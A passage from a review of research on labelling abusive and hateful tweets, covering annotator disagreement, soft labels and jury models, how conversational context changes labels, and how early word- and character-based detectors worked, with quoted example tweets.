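Repeat labelling can separate some of these causes. If several people rate the same tweets more than once, a researcher can divide each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + tweet + annotator + (annotator × tweet) + noise

The tweet term is how far people in general rate that tweet above or below the average. The annotator term is how severely a person rates tweets overall, so it captures differences in threshold. The annotator × tweet term is a person's consistent reaction to a particular tweet, beyond what the other terms predict. Differences in knowledge or values appear mainly in this term. Noise is whatever changes when the same person rates the same tweet again. With only one rating per person and tweet, the last two terms cannot be separated, so an accidental rating looks the same as one the person would give again.

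In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label the same items twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people completed both rounds. The researchers chose 50 items from a dataset of offensive language because the original annotators had disagreed about them. On these items, people agreed with each other 68.3% of the time and with their own earlier labels only 74.4% of the time.

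Two annotators disagreed 31.7% of the time, while a person disagreed with their own earlier label 25.6% of the time. The gap of about 6 percentage points is a rough measure of stable differences between people, because interchangeable annotators would agree with themselves no more often than with each other. About four fifths of the disagreement could therefore have arisen without any lasting difference in values. If people remembered their earlier answers, they would look more consistent than they are, and the true share due to stable differences would be even smaller. However, some of the changed labels may have come from people with steady values who were judging items close to their threshold.

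Noise and stable differences between annotators probably both contribute substantially to disagreement, in proportions that depend on the tweets and the annotators. Martinez found large and consistent differences between people, which seems to conflict with the results of Abercrombie and colleagues, but the two studies used different methods. Martinez excluded inconsistent raters and used a nine-point scale, while Abercrombie and colleagues used two labels and waited two weeks before having annotators label the items again. Both samples were also unusual: one consisted of anti-immigrant tweets and the other of items that had already divided annotators.

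Abercrombie and colleagues also tried to diagnose why annotators disagree on individual items. They proposed that when annotators disagree with each other about an item, it is subjective if they are consistent with themselves, and ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled if they are not. By this rule, 18% of the offensive-language items were subjective and 30% were ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled. To check the rule, two researchers read the items and judged whether each was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They agreed little with each other on offensive language (kappa 0.26), and across all four tasks in the study their final judgements did not predict how much annotators had agreed with each other or themselves. Either the rule does not work or experts cannot recognise these causes by reading a text, but the experiment does not show which.

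Researchers very rarely check whether annotators give the same label when they see the same item again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported this consistency, only one of which was about abusive language.

Consistent labels can also be wrong, because an annotator who lacks a relevant fact will make the same mistake every time. Someone who does not know that some forums use "skypes" as a code word for Jewish people may label a hateful tweet as harmless twice, two weeks apart, with complete confidence. If the label changes after the term is explained, the annotator lacked knowledge; if it doesn't, the disagreement is more likely to be about values.

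A team could combine these tests on a small scale. Twenty people could rate the same 100 tweets, rate them again two weeks later, then a third time with the parent tweet, and a fourth time with an explanation of any coded terms as well. Adding the parent tweet and the explanation in separate rounds would let the team tell which one changed someone's mind. The four rounds would produce 8,000 judgements. Founta and colleagues collected 400,000 for their dataset, so this would have added 2% to their work.

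## Turning conflicting labels into training and test data

Three of five annotators called the tweet "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist" offensive, according to Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*. Most training and test programs require one label per tweet, so someone has to decide how to convert the five votes. The choice depends largely on whether the project is prescriptive (all annotators apply one standard) or descriptive (annotators give their own judgement).

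| Method | What the five votes become | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Offensive" | Prescriptive projects where most disagreements are slips |
| Expert adjudication | Whatever the expert decides | Prescriptive projects whose guidelines can settle most disputes |
| Discarding disputed tweets | Nothing | Some training sets, but not test sets |
| Soft label | 0.6 offensive, 0.4 not | Descriptive projects that need the spread of opinion |
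| One output per annotator | Five separate labels | Descriptive projects with many labels from each person |
| Chosen jury | The verdict of the people selected | Projects that can say whose judgement should count |

### Majority labels and adjudication

A majority vote is an easy way to remove occasional mistakes when annotators share a standard, but it can make the labels inconsistent when they don't. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two texts that contain the same phrase but go to different groups of annotators. Most of one group find the phrase offensive and most of the other group do not, so the texts get opposite labels even if every annotator was consistent.

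A vote can also override the judgment of the people attacked. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, describes majority voting as a main source of demographic discrimination in datasets. In HS-Brexit, for example, three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people labelled 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit for hate speech. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate and the others did not. These tweets are three-to-three ties, and the 2023 paper gives ties a random label. Each group had only three people, so the pattern may partly reflect the individuals, but a random label is hard to defend on any definition of hate speech.

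In adjudication, an expert reads each disputed tweet and picks a label. This works well if the expert can point to the guideline that decides the case. If no guideline does, the team has found a gap to fix. Without such guidelines, adjudication just replaces the opinions of five annotators with the opinion of one expert. When Waseem and Hovy's reviewer changed labels, for instance, she nearly always changed them in the same direction.

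### Discarding disputed tweets

Some researchers drop the tweets that divide annotators. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) measured how much easier this makes the task. They collected five labels for each of 10,753 English tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. To get enough difficult cases, they ran five slightly different classifiers on a larger collection and chose equal numbers of tweets from three groups, those on which the classifiers were unanimous, those that split them four to one and those that split them three to two. The human annotators were unanimous on 42% of the final tweets, split four to one on 29% and split three to two on 28%.

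The researchers then trained a detector on the tweets with at least four matching votes and tested it separately on each kind. They also relabelled 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive language, and recalculated the scores of 81 submitted systems.

| Annotators' votes on the test tweets | F1 of the researchers' detector | Average F1 of the OffensEval systems |
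|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| Four to one | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| Three to two | 0.574 | 0.656 |

The researchers' data was balanced between offensive and inoffensive tweets, so guessing would score about 0.5. Their detector did little better than that on the most disputed tweets, which had split annotators three to two. Its three scores average 0.73, but the same detector averages 0.81 when the three-to-two tweets are left out. Only 113 of the relabelled OffensEval tweets had split three to two, which helps explain why most entrants had scored above 0.90.

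Discarding tweets that divide annotators also removes a much larger share of the abusive tweets than of the harmless ones. Leonardelli and colleagues estimated that, across the 400,000 tweets from which they drew their sample, annotators would have split three to two on about 12%, including 39% of the tweets with an offensive majority but only 9% of the rest. A test set without these tweets would lack more than a third of the abuse, mostly the abuse that is hardest to recognise.

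The low scores are partly due to the test labels, which are also unstable. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a tweet offensive, a random panel of five would still return a majority for "not offensive" 32% of the time. In those cases, a detector that correctly predicted the majority opinion among all annotators would be marked wrong.

Discarding disputed tweets from the training data is easier to justify. Adding them lowered the detector's average F1 from 0.755 to 0.745. But their labels still carried some information. A detector trained only on tweets that split annotators three to two scored 0.639, compared with 0.505 when Leonardelli and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones.

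### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the votes as shares, so the tweet about German tourists becomes 0.6 offensive and 0.4 not. Suppose model A gives it a 0.95 probability of being offensive and model B gives it 0.60. Both models would flag the tweet at a threshold of 0.5, so accuracy and F1 cannot tell them apart. Cross-entropy loss can:

loss = −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the model's probability and *q* is the label, which is 1 for the majority label and 0.6 for the soft label. Lower values are better.

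| Measure | Model A (0.95) | Model B (0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against the majority label | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Loss against the soft label | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Manhattan distance from the soft label | 0.70 | 0 |

Model A scores better than the other model against the majority label but worse against the soft label. Nearly all of its soft-label loss of 1.23 comes from giving a probability of only 0.05 to the answer that two of the five people chose.

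Model B matches the votes exactly, yet its loss is 0.67, the entropy of a three-to-two split and the lowest loss any prediction can achieve here. Datasets with more disagreement therefore produce higher losses even for perfect models, so cross-entropy scores from different datasets are not comparable. Cross-entropy can also give different losses to predictions that are equally far from the actual share. A prediction of 0.25 is as far from 0.60 as model A's 0.95, but its loss is lower, at 0.95, even though it would leave the tweet unflagged. Partly for such reasons, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, switched to Manhattan distance for simple categories. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, so model A's prediction and the prediction of 0.25 both score 0.70.

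Even with these measures, five votes give only a rough estimate of public opinion. If 60% of the public would call a tweet abusive, the share in a random panel of five has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. A soft label for a single tweet is therefore unreliable, though the errors partly cancel out over thousands of tweets.

A team can also train on soft labels by minimising the same loss. One reason to do so is that training on majority labels makes a model certain about tweets that divided annotators. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the majority labels of the 10,753 tweets and mapped how the network arranged the tweets internally. In over 98% of the clusters, the network gave at least 90% of the tweets the same label, and this pattern held even for highly disputed tweets.

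The evidence that soft labels fix this is mixed. On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues got 57.9% accuracy on disputed posts with majority labels and 57.7% with soft labels. But they counted a prediction as correct if it matched the majority, whereas soft labels train a model to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the predicted and actual shares on the same dataset, using a distance that is zero for a perfect match. For one type of model, the distance fell from 0.180 with majority labels to 0.118 with soft labels, while ordinary accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.687. For another, the distance rose from 0.125 to 0.139 with one version of soft labels. The soft versions also used a different record of the words annotators had highlighted, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

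### One output per annotator

A soft label records how many people objected but not who they were. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept that information by predicting each annotator's label separately. In their model, a shared BERT network first turns a post into 768 numbers. A separate small output layer for each annotator then converts those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. Training uses only the labels that exist, so a post labeled by three annotators adjusts their three output layers and the shared network. For a new post, the model predicts every annotator's label and takes the majority.

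They tested it on 27,665 posts from Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. It scored an F1 of 59.5 against the majority label, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary model, and took only about two minutes longer to train. The two models disagreed about 1,945 posts, and the new one matched the majority label on roughly 65% of them. Most of the posts that only the new model got right were harmless ones that the ordinary model had flagged, many of which contained slurs or the names of social groups. This suggests that it relied somewhat less on individual words. But it also flagged fewer posts overall and caught only 60% of the hateful ones, compared with 69% for the ordinary model, so raising the ordinary model's threshold might have achieved part of the same improvement.

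The variance among the predicted votes also tracked real disagreement better than the ordinary model's confidence did. This variance, on a scale from 0 to 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the majority prediction was right and 0.170 when the prediction was wrong.

Muhumuza and colleagues found no such gain in accuracy on HateXplain. With one output for each of 106 annotators, accuracy on disputed posts fell to 54.5%, although the model was much less confident when it was wrong about posts split between hateful and offensive. A likely reason is the amount of data per person. The Gab annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, while some HateXplain annotators had labelled as few as 50. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues saw something similar when they predicted six emotions in Reddit posts. Their method beat the ordinary model on two emotions with all 82 annotators, and on four after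 they removed everyone with 1,000 labels or fewer. A project that expects to use this method should hire fewer annotators and give each one more tweets.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

When a detector takes the majority of the predicted votes, its verdict still depends on who happened to take the annotation job. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead has the person running the detector choose the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men with a given mix of races and political views. The model uses the text and what it has learned about each annotator and the groups they belong to to predict how that person would rate a new comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, without anyone seeing the comment. The program then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and uses the median of these averages as the verdict.

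The researchers trained the model on 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 people. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that knew people's groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81, so less than a third of the improvement came from group membership alone. Some of the rest probably comes from learning how strict each person is, which does not require understanding their values.

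Sixteen moderators from Discord and Reddit then chose juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-white members in their juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. These juries changed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on divisive comments. This shows that the choice of jury affects moderation decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. That would depend on whether the platform's users accepted them.

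### Competitions that score disagreement

Two series of shared tasks, in which teams build systems for the same data, have tested these methods on tweets. The first series, Learning with Disagreements, began in 2021 and turned to abuse in 2023. Three of its four datasets that year consisted of tweets: an Arabic set labelled for sexism, HS-Brexit, and the 10,753 tweets from Leonardelli and colleagues. On the last of these, the best (lowest) cross-entropy was 0.472. Judging by how the annotators split, a system that matched their votes perfectly would score about 0.34, and one that ignored the text and always predicted the average vote share would score about 0.64. The best systems thus closed a little over half the gap. Across all four datasets, the single labels from the 14 best entries were wrong 46% of the time on the most disputed items.

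The latest edition, in 2025, had no abuse dataset. The closest was a set of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit that people had labelled as ironic or not. Teams had to predict the share of annotators who chose each label and each annotator's own answer. The second task was much harder. The best system was wrong about 28.9% of individual answers, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped the winning system a great deal, while demographic information added almost nothing. The 2025 organisers note that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results are weak evidence of how well the systems would predict new annotators' answers.

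The other series, EXIST, concerns sexism and has included annotator disagreement since 2023. Its tweet dataset has about 10,000 tweets in English and Spanish, each by a different author. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of scoring systems. The soft score compares the share of votes a system predicts for each label with the annotators' actual votes. The hard score for detecting sexism uses only tweets on which more than three annotators agreed, so it leaves out the most evenly divided tweets and will tend to overstate how well systems perform.

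EXIST's main label is also a poor substitute for an abuse label, because it covers tweets that report or condemn sexism. One woman's account of waking on the subway with a stranger's hand on her leg counts as a positive example. A detector trained on that label would learn to flag people who describe harassment, unless its developers also used EXIST's separate label for the writer's intention. The 2025 edition was the last to include tweets. According to EXIST 2026's *Why EXIST?*, the latest edition covered only memes and videos, and added eye-tracking, heart-rate and brain-activity data from people who viewed them. Teams submitted 1,306 sets of predictions, 523 of them with soft labels.

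### From a distribution to a decision

Removing a tweet is a yes-or-no decision, so a platform that uses soft labels has to set a threshold for it. Majority voting fixes this threshold at 50% before training starts. If a model instead predicts the share of annotators who would label a tweet abusive, the platform can choose the threshold later and use different ones for different actions.

One way to choose it is to compare the costs of the two errors. If *p* is the probability that a tweet breaks the rules, hiding it is worthwhile when

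*p* > cost of hiding a harmless tweet ÷ (cost of hiding a harmless tweet + cost of leaving up an abusive one).

If hiding a harmless tweet is three times as bad as leaving up an abusive one, the threshold for hiding is 0.75 and the tweet about German tourists stays up. The threshold falls to 0.25 and the tweet is hidden if leaving up an abusive tweet is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one.

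This calculation suits a prescriptive project, where a split vote can reflect uncertainty about whether a tweet breaks a rule. In a descriptive project, 0.60 is the share of people who object, so the threshold sets the share that must object before the platform acts. Lowering it will not always protect a small group. If a group makes up 5% of annotators and only its members recognise a coded insult, the share who object never rises above 0.05, and a threshold that low would remove many harmless tweets. To protect that group, the platform would have to give it more seats on the jury.

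A platform can also use two thresholds and send every tweet that scores between them to a person. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest sending a tweet to a person when the labels predicted for individual annotators disagree. This will miss some disputed tweets, because models are not very good at predicting disagreement. Leonardelli and colleagues could not train BERT to separate ambiguous tweets from clear ones, and Zhang and Çöltekin found that models often underestimate how strongly the most polarising posts divide people.

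Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its moderation decisions. They hold that the organisation running the classifier remains responsible, and recommend that it publish the jury's composition and let outsiders try other juries. The organisation should take the same responsibility for the threshold and be as open about it, since annotators do not set it and may never learn what it is. If a platform removes a tweet at a threshold of 0.60, the user should be able to find out who chose that threshold and why.

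## Labelling a tweet with its conversation in view

Menini and colleagues collected labels for the same 8,018 tweets twice to find out how much annotators' labels depend on the conversation. In the first round, three crowdworkers judged each tweet after seeing all the earlier tweets in its thread that the researchers could retrieve. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the tweets without the earlier ones. By majority vote, workers labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without context and 800 (10%) with it.

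One of the tweets reads "hell yeah bitches hate that shit". It replies to someone who had just resolved to stop calling women "bitches" and used the word again while saying so. Menini and colleagues think the two are probably friends and the reply is a joke. The tweet does not attack the person it answers, though a reader may still dislike the word.

The drop of 672 abusive labels is a net figure. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, compared each tweet's two labels and found that 1,070 tweets had changed label. For both figures to be right, about 871 tweets must have lost the abusive label in context and 199 must have gained it. One tweet that gained the label begins "This is adorable", which sounds friendly on its own, but the same person's earlier tweets call the other user a "snowflake" and a "poor kid".

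Accidental label changes should be about equally common in both directions, so they could explain many of the 199 gains but not the much larger number of losses. Because the workers judged every tweet in context first, a gradual change in how strict they were could explain some of the losses. Menini and colleagues could have checked for this by reversing the order for half the tweets, but did not.

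One member of Anuchitanukul's team read all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and judged the reason for each change. In this one person's opinion, context was needed in 55% of cases, or about 7% of the whole dataset. In another 21%, the workers had misjudged the tweet when they saw it alone, and in 10% they had misjudged it in context. The remaining 14% were unclear either way. One tweet about "slithery sinister bastards" is about snakes, and replies to a report of a missing man found inside a python. Another calls the president "a disgusting excuse for a human". Workers stopped labelling it abusive once they saw earlier tweets accusing him of sexual assault, although the researcher thought it was abusive in both conditions. Context changes what the words mean in the snake tweet, but only supplies a reason for the insult in the tweet about the president. Guidelines for labelling in context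 therefore need to state whether an insult still counts as abuse when the writer had a reason for it.

### Profanity and the abusive label

Menini and colleagues also checked each tweet against a list of profanities and measured how closely profanity went with the abusive label. They used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no properties:

φ = (*P*(both) − *pq*) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

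Here *p* is the share of tweets that contain profanity, *q* is the share labelled abusive, and *P*(both) is the share with both. Phi was 0.77 when workers saw the tweets alone and 0.39 when they also saw the context.

Part of this fall is arithmetical, because phi can reach 1 only if *p* and *q* are equal, and context changed *q* while the tweets' wording stayed the same. If 18% of the tweets contained profanity, for example, the highest possible phi would be 1 without context and 0.70 with it.

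If context had made workers drop 46% of their abusive labels at random, whether or not the tweet contained profanity, phi would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.54, whatever the value of *p*. So about 60% of the fall in phi could have happened without any change in how workers treated swearing, but the rest required such a change.

Menini and colleagues do not report how many tweets contained profanity. If it was 18%, their figures imply the following.

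| Tweets | Labelled abusive when seen alone | Labelled abusive in context |
|---|---|---|
| With profanity | 81% | 35% |
| Without profanity | 4% | 4% |

The exact percentages depend on that assumption, but tweets with profanity account for at least four fifths of the net drop in abusive labels for any share of profanity compatible with a phi of 0.77. The labels from isolated tweets therefore push a detector much more strongly towards treating swearing as abuse.

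### The opposite result on Wikipedia

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) found that context made people see more abuse. They took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and had two groups of crowdworkers label them as toxic or not. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent comment and the discussion title. With context, the number of comments labelled toxic rose from 11 to 16. Thirteen labels changed, nine of them to toxic. One of those nine comments was a reply beginning "Pigs Are People Too" to someone who had asked what would happen if a user was a lesbian.

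Thirteen changes are too few to establish a direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time.

A larger dataset from the same researchers gives stronger evidence. Workers who saw no context labelled 59 of 10,000 comments toxic (0.6%), while workers who saw context labelled 151 of another 10,000 toxic (1.5%). That gap is much too large to come from the random choice of comments. However, the two conditions used different workers, and those with context also had to say whether the parent comment was less, more or equally toxic. This was meant to make them read the parent, but it may also have made them look harder for toxicity.

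The choice of workers seems to have mattered more than context. Both datasets were random samples of talk page comments, but without context, workers labelled 4.4% of the small sample toxic and 0.6% of the large one. Only workers with a record of high accuracy could label the small sample, whereas anyone on the site could label the large one.

### Why the totals moved in opposite directions

Two later studies cover news comments and Reddit. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 news comments that raters had already judged without context and collected new judgements from people who also saw the parent comment. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. When the judgements were converted to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of comments kept the same label.

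Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments in which the parent or the reply contained a word from a list of hate terms. Separate groups of crowdworkers, some shown the parent and some not, labelled the reply as hate, counter-hate (speech that challenges hate) or neutral. The label differed between the two conditions for 38.3% of replies.

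| Study | Text | Context shown | Annotators in the two conditions | Abusive without context | Abusive with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menini and colleagues | Tweets | All earlier tweets retrieved | Same pool | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| Xenos and colleagues | News comments | Parent | Different | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, small set | Wikipedia comments | Parent and title | Different | 4.4% | 6.4% |
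| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, large set | Wikipedia comments | Parent and title | Different | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Reddit comments | Parent | Different | About 25% | 28% |

The figures for the news comments come from *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), where a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of context. Yue reports that most comments in the wider collection had four original raters, so two toxic votes were enough, whereas the new panels had five raters and needed three. If one person in five would call a comment toxic, a panel of four would label it toxic 18% of the time and a panel of five only 6%. Xenos and colleagues report that the original panels had ten people, which would make this problem smaller.

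The amount of context does not explain the opposite results. Menini and colleagues' workers saw whole threads, but 3,493 of the tweets had only one earlier tweet, and showing it still lowered the share labelled abusive from 20.0% to 11.6%. Among tweets with six or more earlier tweets, the share fell by about as many percentage points, from 14.1% to 6.2%. Tweets with longer contexts were less often labelled abusive, as Menini and colleagues observe, but this was also true when workers could not see the threads, so it must partly reflect the kinds of conversation that become long.

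Using separate annotators does not explain the direction of the effect either, because Xenos and colleagues did so and toxicity fell, but it makes the size of each effect less certain. Platform is harder to rule out as an explanation because each study used a different one and also chose its texts differently.

The counts fit a simpler explanation, that the datasets differ in how many texts look abusive when read alone. Context can remove the label only from texts that look abusive alone and add it only to texts that look harmless. On Wikipedia, 11 comments could lose the label and 239 could gain it. Far more of Menini and colleagues' tweets could lose it, because they came from Founta and colleagues' dataset, which included extra tweets with offensive words.

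| Study | Looked abusive alone, lost the label in context | Looked harmless alone, gained the label in context |
|---|---|---|
| Menini and colleagues | 871 of 1,472 (59%) | 199 of 6,546 (3.0%) |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, small set | 4 of 11 (36%) | 9 of 239 (3.8%) |
| Yu and colleagues | About 36% | About 16% |

The first two studies are much more alike than their totals suggest. If labels in the Wikipedia sample had changed at the Twitter rates, six or seven texts would have lost the abusive label and about seven would have gained it, close to the actual four and nine. At those rates, context lowers the total if more than about 5% of texts look abusive alone, and raises it if fewer do. Founta and colleagues' random tweets were probably 4% to 8% abusive or hateful, so in an ordinary sample of tweets context might change many individual labels but hardly change the total. This estimate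 is rough because the rates include accidental changes and may differ for tweets not selected for offensive words.

Choosing texts by their bad words does not guarantee that a smaller share will be labelled hateful once annotators see the conversation. Yu and colleagues chose Reddit comments this way, and the share labelled hateful still rose slightly. In many of their pairs of comments and replies, the hate term was in the parent comment, and a mild reply can endorse a hateful comment. For example, "A brick is more effective" seems harmless until one learns that the writer of the parent comment wanted to hit a woman in the face with a chair. Anuchitanukul and colleagues likewise found that tweets often gained the abusive label because the conversation before them was negative.

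Context also lets annotators recognise people who object to abuse. Of the replies that Yu and colleagues' workers labelled counter-hate with the parent in view, 55% had looked neutral without it and 19% had looked hateful. One such reply was "You're a sick person". (The paper's text describes these percentages the other way round, but its table gives them as shares of the labels made with the parent.) A detector trained on labels made without context would learn to flag some of the people who confront abusers.

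The share of posts labelled toxic can stay the same while individual labels change in both directions. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, had a language model write conversations around machine-written statements about eight social groups. Annotators rated 40.0% of posts toxic both with and without the added conversation. But context tended to move labels towards toxic for statements about Muslims, women and Black people, and towards non-toxic for the other groups. Real conversations may have different effects, but this result is a good reason to report changes in each direction and for each group attacked.

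### Stereotypes that depend on the thread

Bourgeade and colleagues asked annotators whether they needed the context. They collected 5,357 French tweets from conversations that began with 42 tweets, which they found through anti-immigrant hashtags and prominent accounts that tended to use them. Annotators found a stereotype about immigrants in 634 tweets and said they needed the conversation to understand it in 431 of these (68%).

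In one conversation, the opening tweet compared illegal immigrants' right to protest with that of the yellow vests, a French protest movement. A reply that agrees with such a comparison can express a stereotype without mentioning immigrants. A detector that looks for identity terms or insults would miss it.

The 68% applies only to tweets containing a stereotype, in conversations chosen for their hostility to immigrants. Anuchitanukul and colleagues report that in a Reddit dataset labelled for abuse more broadly, annotators said they needed context for 1,410 abusive entries, about a third of the total. Both figures depend on annotators' own accounts of what they needed, and someone who has already read the thread may find it hard to judge how the tweet would read without it.

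### How much of the thread to show

More context is not always better. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing more of the earlier comments, workers tended to ignore the context completely. Yu and colleagues showed only the parent, partly because reading a full conversation can influence an annotator's position on the subject. But Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that tweets in Twitter threads often respond to something much earlier than their parent.

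A reasonable default is to show annotators the parent tweet and the opening tweet, with a button that reveals everything in between. The team should record who presses the button and for which tweets, because this shows which tweets people found hard to judge from the default view. The tool used for *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) automatically logged when annotators consulted the context.

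Annotators may need to see more than tweets to label replies to news organisations. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators saw both the news outlet's tweet and the full article. Layout can also matter, since readers use it to work out who is answering whom. *ToxiREX* (2026) describes showing annotators a reproduction of the conversation as it could have appeared on Reddit.

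### Checking that annotators read it

Yu and colleagues showed workers the parent first. After a short delay that depended on the parent's length, workers could click to reveal the reply, and after another delay they could submit a label. The researchers also blocked workers who had submitted more than ten tasks at an average of under five seconds each. The delays give workers less reason to skip the reading, but they can still wait without reading.

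A question about the parent tweet is a better test of whether annotators read it. Researchers could ask what the parent tweet is about or whom the reply addresses, to avoid drawing attention to toxicity. *ToxiREX* had annotators mark the words in the comment or its context that carried the meaning, which takes longer but gives researchers evidence they can inspect.

Hidden test items can also pair the same reply with different parents. Xenos and colleagues give the example "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile but could answer a question about the title of a film. A team could show it once after that question and once after a request to join a conversation. An annotator who gives both versions the same label has probably not read the parents, which ordinary test items with obvious answers would not reveal.

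Before a language model replaces human raters, a team should also compare its labels with human labels made in context. Yue compared the model Claude Haiku 5.5 with Xenos and colleagues' raters, and both saw the parent comment. For each level deeper in a thread, the raters found 0.13 percentage points less toxicity, while Haiku found 1.92 points more. Much of the difference was associated with words such as "you". When Haiku didn't see the parent comment, it flagged 12% of harmless comments with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. Telling it that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the problem worse. These were news comments, but replies on Twitter also address people constantly, so the same problem could arise there.

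### Deleted parent tweets

If a tweet has been deleted and the annotation screen doesn't show that it is missing, a reply to it can seem to answer a different tweet. For example, "You're disgusting" might have answered a racist tweet that is now gone, but appear to answer the harmless one before it. A program can detect the missing tweet from the ID of the tweet being answered, and the screen should then display a notice that a tweet is missing.

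Davidson and colleagues told their annotators to think about the context in which a tweet might appear, but *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* warns that this could make labels more subjective. It is safer to let annotators say that they cannot tell. Pavlopoulos and colleagues offered "unsure" as an option and listed lack of context among the reasons for choosing it. *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) describes an "unclear" label for worrying language that an expert could not judge without more context.

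When a reply's parent tweet is missing, a team may leave the reply out of its main comparison of labels with and without context, but should keep it in the dataset and report how many such replies there are. Abusive tweets are more likely to disappear, so the missing parents probably include many hostile ones. Dropping every reply to them would remove some of the best examples of people endorsing abuse or objecting to it.

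### Recording "context needed"

Whether a tweet is abusive and whether an annotator needed context to decide are separate questions, so they need separate fields. Bourgeade and colleagues asked the second question only about tweets in which annotators had found a stereotype. That suits a study of hidden stereotypes, but it would miss the most common change in Menini and colleagues' data, where tweets that looked abusive on their own turned out to be harmless in context. Annotators of a general abuse dataset should therefore answer the second question for every tweet.

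Collecting labels both with and without context is more reliable, but it doubles the number of judgements. Menini and colleagues collected about 48,000 over two rounds. A team that cannot collect that many could use both conditions for a random subset of tweets, showing half of them in context first and the other half alone first. It should also have people label some tweets twice in the same condition, to measure how often labels change by chance.

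The team could then spend any remaining budget on tweets that are likely to depend on context. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which comments depend on context, then had people label 250 comments it selected and 250 random ones in context. By their measure, 39.6% of the selected comments were sensitive to context, compared with 17.2% of the random ones. The team should mark tweets selected this way in the dataset, because they would make context seem more important than it is in ordinary conversations.

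## Detectors that read only the tweet

Many abuse detectors receive only the target tweet's text, even if annotators saw the whole conversation, so they rely only on surface features. Newer detectors take more account of how words combine but still make several of the mistakes that early ones made.

### How text becomes a score

The first detectors searched for words on a list of profanities. Waseem and Hovy describe a later version that also caught misspelled slurs, by counting the single-letter changes needed to turn a word into one on the list. Neither version could find abuse that contained no listed word or misspelling of one.

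Statistical classifiers instead learn a weight for each feature from labelled tweets. A logistic regression computes

*P*(abusive) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the value of a feature, such as how often a word occurs, *w* is its weight, and *b* is a starting value. Suppose *b* is −2, "stupid" has a weight of 1, "bitch" 2.5 and every other word 0. "You stupid bitch" then has a *z* of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. "He called me a stupid bitch", which the person attacked might write, gets the same score. The model could learn a negative weight for the sequence "called me a", but only if enough harmless training tweets contain it.

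Waseem and Hovy's classifier used sequences of up to four characters and reached an F1 of 73.89 (out of 100), compared with 64.58 for whole words. One advantage of character sequences is that they connect related spellings. A word-based model treats "biitch" as a new word, but the misspelling contains seven of the nine sequences of two to four characters in "bitch".

The strongest cues for racism were mostly fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim", such as "slam" and "usli". A tweet wishing Muslims a happy Eid would contain some of these too. The list also included single letters such as "e" and "a", which cannot indicate racism. They may have reflected tweet length, since racist tweets averaged 60 characters without spaces and harmless ones 48. For sexism, the strongest cue was "xist", from "sexist", which also appears when someone complains that a remark is sexist. "Not" and "sexist" were the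 most frequent words in the sexist tweets, perhaps because people wrote "I'm not sexist, but".

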